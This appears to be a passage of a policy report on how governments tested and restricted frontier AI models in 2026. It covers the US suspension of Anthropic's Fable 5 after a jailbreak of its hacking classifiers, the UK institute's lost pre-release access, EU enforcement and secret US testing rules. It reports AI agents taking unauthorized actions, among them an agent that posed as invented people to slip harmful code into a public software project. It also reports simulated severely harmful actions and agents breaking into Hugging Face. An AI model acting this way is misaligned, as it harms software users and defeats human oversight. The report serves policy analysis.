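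Accounts of the next day conflict. Administration officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to take the model down and had not been told earlier of a threat to national security. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) gives both versions.

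At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States and, on its face, the British scientists who were testing the safeguards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

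The letter used export law, which normally controls the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

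Both legal grounds were questionable. The department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the software itself is not moved. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. However the courts rule, neither ground depends on what a safety test has found or on whether a model's safeguards meet a standard.

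### Two readings of the directive

The government had a serious concern because the model behind Fable 5's classifiers could write working attacks, and Anthropic had just offered it to the public. If one method could get past the classifiers, a hostile state might extend it or already be using it. According to Semafor, officials suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, though their basis for this is unclear. Anthropic disputed the claim and said that nobody at the White House had raised Chinese access in their conversations. Researchers at several other companies had also reported jailbreaks, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Waiting risked letting someone obtain an attack tool that the government couldn't take back, whereas it could restore access two weeks after an early suspension.

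Anthropic replied that the method gave an attacker nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work in Amazon's report with less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic said that the classifiers deliberately block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless, and that Amazon had got some of these through without reaching the dangerous abilities they protect.

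Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs a security company, agreed. After reading the report, she told *The Atlantic* that it showed experts using Fable 5 to find and repair bugs, with the model "working as intended" for defense (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about the method, which might also unlock more dangerous abilities. To find out, testers would have had to use Amazon's method on problems that only Mythos 5 could solve. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it hasn't published such a test.

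Anthropic was also selective in its own defense. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) listed among the test results that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but left out that the institute had made progress toward one.

The published evidence still favors Anthropic's side of the argument about Amazon's report. The government released neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security pointed out at the time, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. Secret evidence may have justified the order. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers at the US center later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

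### The review and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report together. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more programmers who were fixing ordinary bugs.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organizations. He wrote that the company had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. The version without hacking safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Four days later Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

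In return, Anthropic promised to give designated US government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, supply computing power for research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These promises should give officials better information before the next release, but they include no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find.

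### A finding without a threshold

The Amazon report may not have been the most serious finding about a model on the market that spring. CNAS notes that in April the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

| | GPT-5.5, UK institute | Fable 5, UK institute | Fable 5, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | Worked as a universal jailbreak | Answered single questions about attacks; sometimes carried out several steps | Identified some vulnerabilities and demonstrated one exploit |
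| Time to find | Six hours | A few hours, then about two days | Not published |
| What followed | Model still publicly available in June | Release went ahead during testing | Both models offline within about a day of Amazon's warning |

The table doesn't prove that the government got its priorities backwards, because the models differed in what they could do once jailbroken, and GPT-5.5 was weaker at hacking. The institute also published too little about its Fable 5 jailbreak for outsiders to tell how useful the answers were. Still, it is hard to find a consistent rule in these outcomes. The institute had detailed findings but no power over the release, while the Commerce Department used its very strong power after a phone call from a company.

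With an agreed threshold, everyone would have known beforehand what a finding should lead to. Anthropic and the institute could have agreed, for example, that the company would delay the launch if testers got the model through a complete attack within five days. The testers would then have needed the rest of the five days, and Anthropic would have had to hold the launch until they finished. There is no sign of such an agreement in the published documents.

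After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, even if it works for many kinds of attack. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored 0.

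This comparison is a reasonable way to decide which repairs are urgent, but it would be a risky way to decide on releases, because each release makes the next one look safer. Once one company has released a model that can find a certain kind of vulnerability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a competitor's model no longer counts. Anthropic proposed the scale for deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, and the draft doesn't specify a score at which a company should postpone a launch.

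CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the US center and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and grade the danger. The response could range from a repair to identity checks to cutting off public access. With such a process, officials in June could have checked weaker models for the same behavior before shutting down a product, rather than afterwards.

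Meanwhile, the administration had found a gentler way to slow a release. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, another AI developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government. It said that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It expected to release them more widely within weeks, and said it was still working with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

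## The UK institute's loss of early access, September to October 2026

In September 2026 the UK institute missed pre-release testing of at least one leading American model. According to press reports, the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute. By mid-October the British government said the institute was testing the newest models again.

The institute had lacked early access to some models before. In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. They regarded this as a breach of the Bletchley agreement and called on the next government to name the companies and publish their reasons for refusing. The MPs did not name the companies themselves and, as Computer Weekly noted, were relying on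 reports in Politico. Unlike in 2024, when companies were reluctant to give access, the obstacle in 2026 was at least partly another government.

### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first Anthropic model that the institute had no chance to test before release. Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune's *Build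 machines that serve us*).

Neither statement explains why a government tester should be treated like any other foreign organization. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after the US government's review, yet the institute could still test it. Anthropic may have acted on a request from Washington, or it may have been cautious because the Commerce Department had threatened it with penalties in June over foreigners' access to its models.

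At about the same time, OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra early, a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed to ITPro.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said publicly only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

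The American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless the American reviewers had finished with those models first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order from early June provides for a voluntary preview by the US government before any other trusted partner. A rule that American testers go first need not prevent British testing before release, but in practice it does if the company releases the model as soon as the American review ends.

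The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that the institute was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies to "retain" early access. He did not say that the institute had lost any early access, and The Indian Express observed that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss.

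| Model | Could the institute test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Statements by the Cabinet Office and the institute's director |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | Anthropic's announcement and the director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched September 22 | Reportedly not until after a US review | Unnamed officials; neither company has confirmed it |
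| Gemini 4 Argon | The institute was testing it by October 12 | The minister's speech |

Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind made. The reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing their models. When reporters asked him about access, he answered with a prediction, saying he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models".

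Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute can no longer take early access for granted, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and Mythos 5.1 had by then been on the market for more than three weeks. If the companies did withhold early access to the three models released on September 22, the reversal came too late for those models, which were already out.

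### What testing after release cannot do

A company can change a closed model's safeguards at any time, so a finding made after release still has some use. But until the company fixes the weakness, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. Before release, the company can fix it while only the testers know about it. The company also has a reason to accept unwelcome findings then, because it wants to describe the outside tests in its system card. Acting on the same finding after release may interrupt service for paying customers.

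Models with public weights are a harder case because the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who tests such a model after its release can only warn others what to expect.

Late tests also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. A test of 20 business days that began on the day of release would take four weeks, a third of that period. If the testers first had to wait 17 days for an American review, they would finish 45 days after release, more than halfway through Mythos 5's time as the newest version.

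The institute's record suggests that other testers would not automatically have filled the gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The US center may have reported weaknesses privately, but readers of those cards would have learned much less without the UK institute's tests.

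The institute also had particular reason to examine Mythos 5.1. Weeks before its launch, the institute had reported on 122 hacking tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run that Ticong describes, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, posing as people who did not exist to win approval for it. A human rejected the code. The testers had given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's protections against hacking were off, so ordinary users would not have met the same conditions. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged that the model's behavior had contributed.

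Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the company's own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that these figures don't predict behavior in real use. The institute was well placed to check whether the improvement was real, but could not do so before the launch. It could have examined Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but only with safeguards that block much of the behavior in question.

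Early access does not guarantee a thorough test. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, reminded Narayan in July that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. In September the institute lost the chance to influence a release, though the Fable 5 case showed that the company is free to ignore the findings.

### How Parliament supervises the institute

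Select committees are the main way MPs examine a body like the institute. They can take evidence, question ministers and publish reports, but the government decides whether to act on those reports.

The Business and Trade Committee was conducting an inquiry into AI when the dispute began. It had asked in July to meet the institute, which did not respond until September and then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete on September 7 that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), called the evidence central to the inquiry and demanded a reply by September 15.

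A slow reply in August could have an innocent explanation. But no statute defines the institute's duties and no regulator oversees it, so it has little supervision apart from these meetings. MPs also know little about its work. At a hearing on July 8, Maynard assumed that the institute tested none of the leading models before release. Narayan corrected him, saying it had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and offered to send the committee more detail.

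MPs who ask about particular models usually learn less than that. In January 2026 an MP noted that the institute had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 early and asked whether it had received equivalent access from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to Hansard, Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can obtain, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan (2026) repeated this in March in reply to a question about xAI's Grok. Ministers do give totals, but the October 2025 figure of more than 30 models combined tests before and after release, so it does not show how many models the institute tested early.

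Secrecy before a launch makes sense because naming a model would disclose a company's plans. That reason is much weaker after the launch, and the government has not kept to the rule. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had tested Mythos and Fable before release, the Cabinet Office named GPT-6 Astra in September, and Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon in October. In each case, the institute had obtained the model. If the government names models only when the institute got access, Parliament cannot judge how often access fails. Some weeks after each major release, the government could publish the date the institute received the model, which would reveal very little that a competitor could use.

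The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also took up the question of independence. On September 4 its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she raised the case of Matt Clifford, who had explained the original voluntary testing agreement to MPs in 2023. Clifford had taken what she described as a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford does not run the institute, but his case shows that both sides of these agreements recruit from the same small group of people.

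### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union has taken the opposite approach with its AI Act, which places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind that can serve many different uses. These duties began in August 2025, and on August 2, 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the office's main powers, which are to demand technical documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines.

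*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, which is large enough to influence its decisions.

The office can first require documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. This process suits a regulator checking whether a company has followed the rules. It is quite different from the UK institute's practice of examining one new model after another in the weeks before launch, although Stan reports that the Commission may also evaluate models before release.

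The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. No model evaluation by the office itself appears to be public.

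The EU's legal powers have not yet given it better knowledge than Britain has. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An official promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies, while campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Enforcement also has political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation.

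When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the AI Office had held its new powers for a month, but no organization outside the United States had the model. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so European regulators may have no power over a model sold only to Americans.

### The case for a British law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the party had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office, and there was still none in September 2026. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the government answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them, and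 did not mention the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* credits that approach with flexibility but says many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to carry it out.

After the events of September, more people in Parliament wanted a law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed an independent oversight body that could punish companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and wants a new assessment whenever a system's abilities or safeguards change materially.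 The second requirement would cover a company that passes a test in launch week and loosens its classifiers a month later.

OpenAI now supports mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment for the largest developers. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than smaller competitors can. That is a fair reason to be cautious about OpenAI's motives, but it is not an argument against the rules.

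A legal right of access would have two advantages. It would apply to every company that sells in Britain, including those that have never cared much what the institute thinks of them. It would also make the institute freer to publish, because the institute would no longer need a company's goodwill to get the next model.

Narayan gave the main reply at the July hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained early access through a law, and that Britain had obtained it by building an institute that companies found useful. He did not rule out legislation, but wanted its proponents to show that it would work better than an arrangement that was already working.

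This was a reasonable argument in July. Narayan himself called the access "very tenuous", and by September the institute had lost it for a reason unrelated to its ability. But if the Telegraph is right, lobbying restored the access within weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a bill.

The worry that companies would share less willingly is serious. A law can require a company to hand over a model and certain documents by a certain date, but it cannot easily require engineers to speak with testers every day, build special configurations for them, or volunteer weaknesses they already suspect, all of which helped the institute in 2025. Lawyers might also advise a company to supply only the legal minimum, particularly if the institute could use what it learned to impose a fine. This objection applies most strongly to the proposal by ControlAI, a campaign group, to turn the institute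 into a regulator. The MPs' plan for a separate regulator reduces the problem, though companies would still assume that the institute's findings could reach the regulator.

It is less clear that a British law guaranteeing early access could have prevented the loss of access in September. It would probably have made no difference for Mythos 5.1, because the obvious way to enforce such a right is to forbid sales in Britain until the testers have had the model, and Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there.

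The law would have more effect on a model meant for the general public. If the White House asked the company to make the British testers wait, the company would have to postpone its British launch or persuade Washington to finish sooner. It would then have a commercial reason to argue Britain's case. But British customers would get the model later, and a company might decide that the British market was not worth the trouble.

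Much also depends on whether the US government makes a request or issues an order. According to Politico, the White House made a request, and a company can answer a request by citing its legal duties elsewhere. The June directive was an order backed by criminal penalties, and no American company would defy such an order to satisfy a British regulator, whatever the fine. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* pointed out in July how quickly a decision made abroad could cut Britain off.

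Only an agreement with the US government could deal with that. It might set a deadline for the American review, or let both countries test at the same time, as they did in 2024. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, including cooperation on access to models.

The government now talks more about legislating, but its plans have changed less. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The amendment to the cybersecurity bill later that month may go further, depending on how ministers use it.

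At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of senior MPs part of a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out what he proposed in response, including an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but announced no power to make them accept that help.

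## The US center: more agreements, fewer published results

In 2024 the US center published long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a month later the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The center can now examine models from more companies than it could in 2024, but the public learns less about what it finds.

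### What the companies agreed to

The first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after release. The center would also do joint research with the companies and work with the UK institute to suggest ways to make the models safer.

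The center later renegotiated these agreements, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the renegotiation was meant to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy paper. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

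By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which presumably lets testers use secret knowledge about weapons or attackers that they could not type into a company's ordinary systems. Specialists from other agencies take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

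NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. Its announcements leave out how many days the testers get, whether a company can review a report before it is published, and what happens if the two sides disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. So when the White House stopped the center's reports, the center had no known commitment to publish that it could cite in its defense.

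Within a week, the Commerce Department had taken even the announcement of the new agreements off its website without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

### How publication stopped

The fullest account of the halt is a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, which the *Hindustan Times* reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. White House officials had also ordered the May announcement removed while they finished writing the order.

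This explanation suggests a temporary pause, but the order's deadline for setting up the new testing process passed on August 1, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

The *Journal* article also describes a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the center's role, while David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the industry. Rivalry between offices may therefore have contributed to the halt as much as any danger in the reports did. But the sources were anonymous, and some may have favored one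 side in the dispute.

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows what its reports could add. NIST published it on May 1, about a month before the halt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software engineering test the center built, they scored 44% and 60%. The wider gap on PortBench is probably the better guide to how the models compare, because developers can tune a model to a public test, or the model may have seen the answers in its training data.

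### What still appeared

Despite the halt, the center and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment in July of how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could hack. NIST compared the model with closed American models whose system-level safeguards the testers had disabled. The two governments found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems.

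DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are both Chinese models. A critical report on a Chinese model does not endanger the center's access to American ones, and it suits an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI. But anyone can download and test Kimi K3. The center's reports would be most useful on unreleased American models, which outsiders cannot test.

In October the center issued guidance for companies whose AI agents act without instructions and bypass their controls during training or testing. It wrote this with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend against cyberattacks. ExecutiveGov describes ten voluntary practices, including watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an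 agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

The same month, Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored 67%. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they identified a question's potential for harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

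The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale published the results but kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers. Sharing the work with a company is a sensible way for a small government body to get more done, but it works less well for secret models, which a developer may be unwilling to show to another business.

### Questions from Congress

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned in their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones.

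Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific reasons behind the publication halt, the deleted announcement and the departures of two directors (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan required the center to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so officials had wide discretion not to publish them.

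Khanna set a deadline of September 1. He and the five senators belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel answers. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center either.

### Directors and money

The center lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced out both men, though elsewhere he writes that Fall resigned. Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, became acting director and still held that role in November.

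Even with a director, the center had little say in the summer's biggest decision. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, and that Fall had briefings on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mainly on senior officials and business leaders whom the president listened to.

The center had about $15 million for 2026, made up of its annual $10 million from Congress and about $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. In July, members of the House were considering a bill that would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. Another draft bill would authorize $100 million, which is closer to what Britain spends.

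### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on June 2, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a separate route for testing models that are good at hacking. It works in four steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
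2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

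In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, roughly the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum for outside testing. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still comply. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

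The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The center's own agreements therefore still matter for biological and chemical risks.

The order does not mention the center. It includes the commerce secretary only as someone other departments consult, through the director of NIST. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows far more about real cyberattacks than a civilian laboratory does. But the center could share its findings with other researchers and the public, which an intelligence agency is much less likely to do.

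Nobody outside the government checks the NSA's judgment either. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that research centers funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They could catch technical mistakes but would be less able to resist political pressure, because they depend on the department that contains the NSA.

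### A framework that only the companies have seen

The administration finished the detailed rules for this process, known as the voluntary framework, by its August 1 deadline. On August 4 it went through them in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. Even allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

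The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often opposes the administration in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides agreed that month on which documents the government would look for. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported, though it had to provide an index of the withheld documents. The entries below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds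 All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | National security; a cybersecurity information law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
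| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the same information law; confidential business information |

The first message in the index approving trusted partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing organizations to receive unreleased models before they had completed the rules for it. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing them.

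The national security exemption is also hard to reconcile with the earlier reports, because it applies only to properly classified information and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. The government may have classified some or all of it since, or the reports may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by November 6.

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) makes Protect Democracy's broader argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers can have them. The order doesn't give the government that power. But the companies had seen the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models under a different law, so a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. If officials used that pressure to favor one company over another, outsiders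 would have no written rule to check the decision against. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) describes critics' fear that the government may be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

### How much secrecy testing needs

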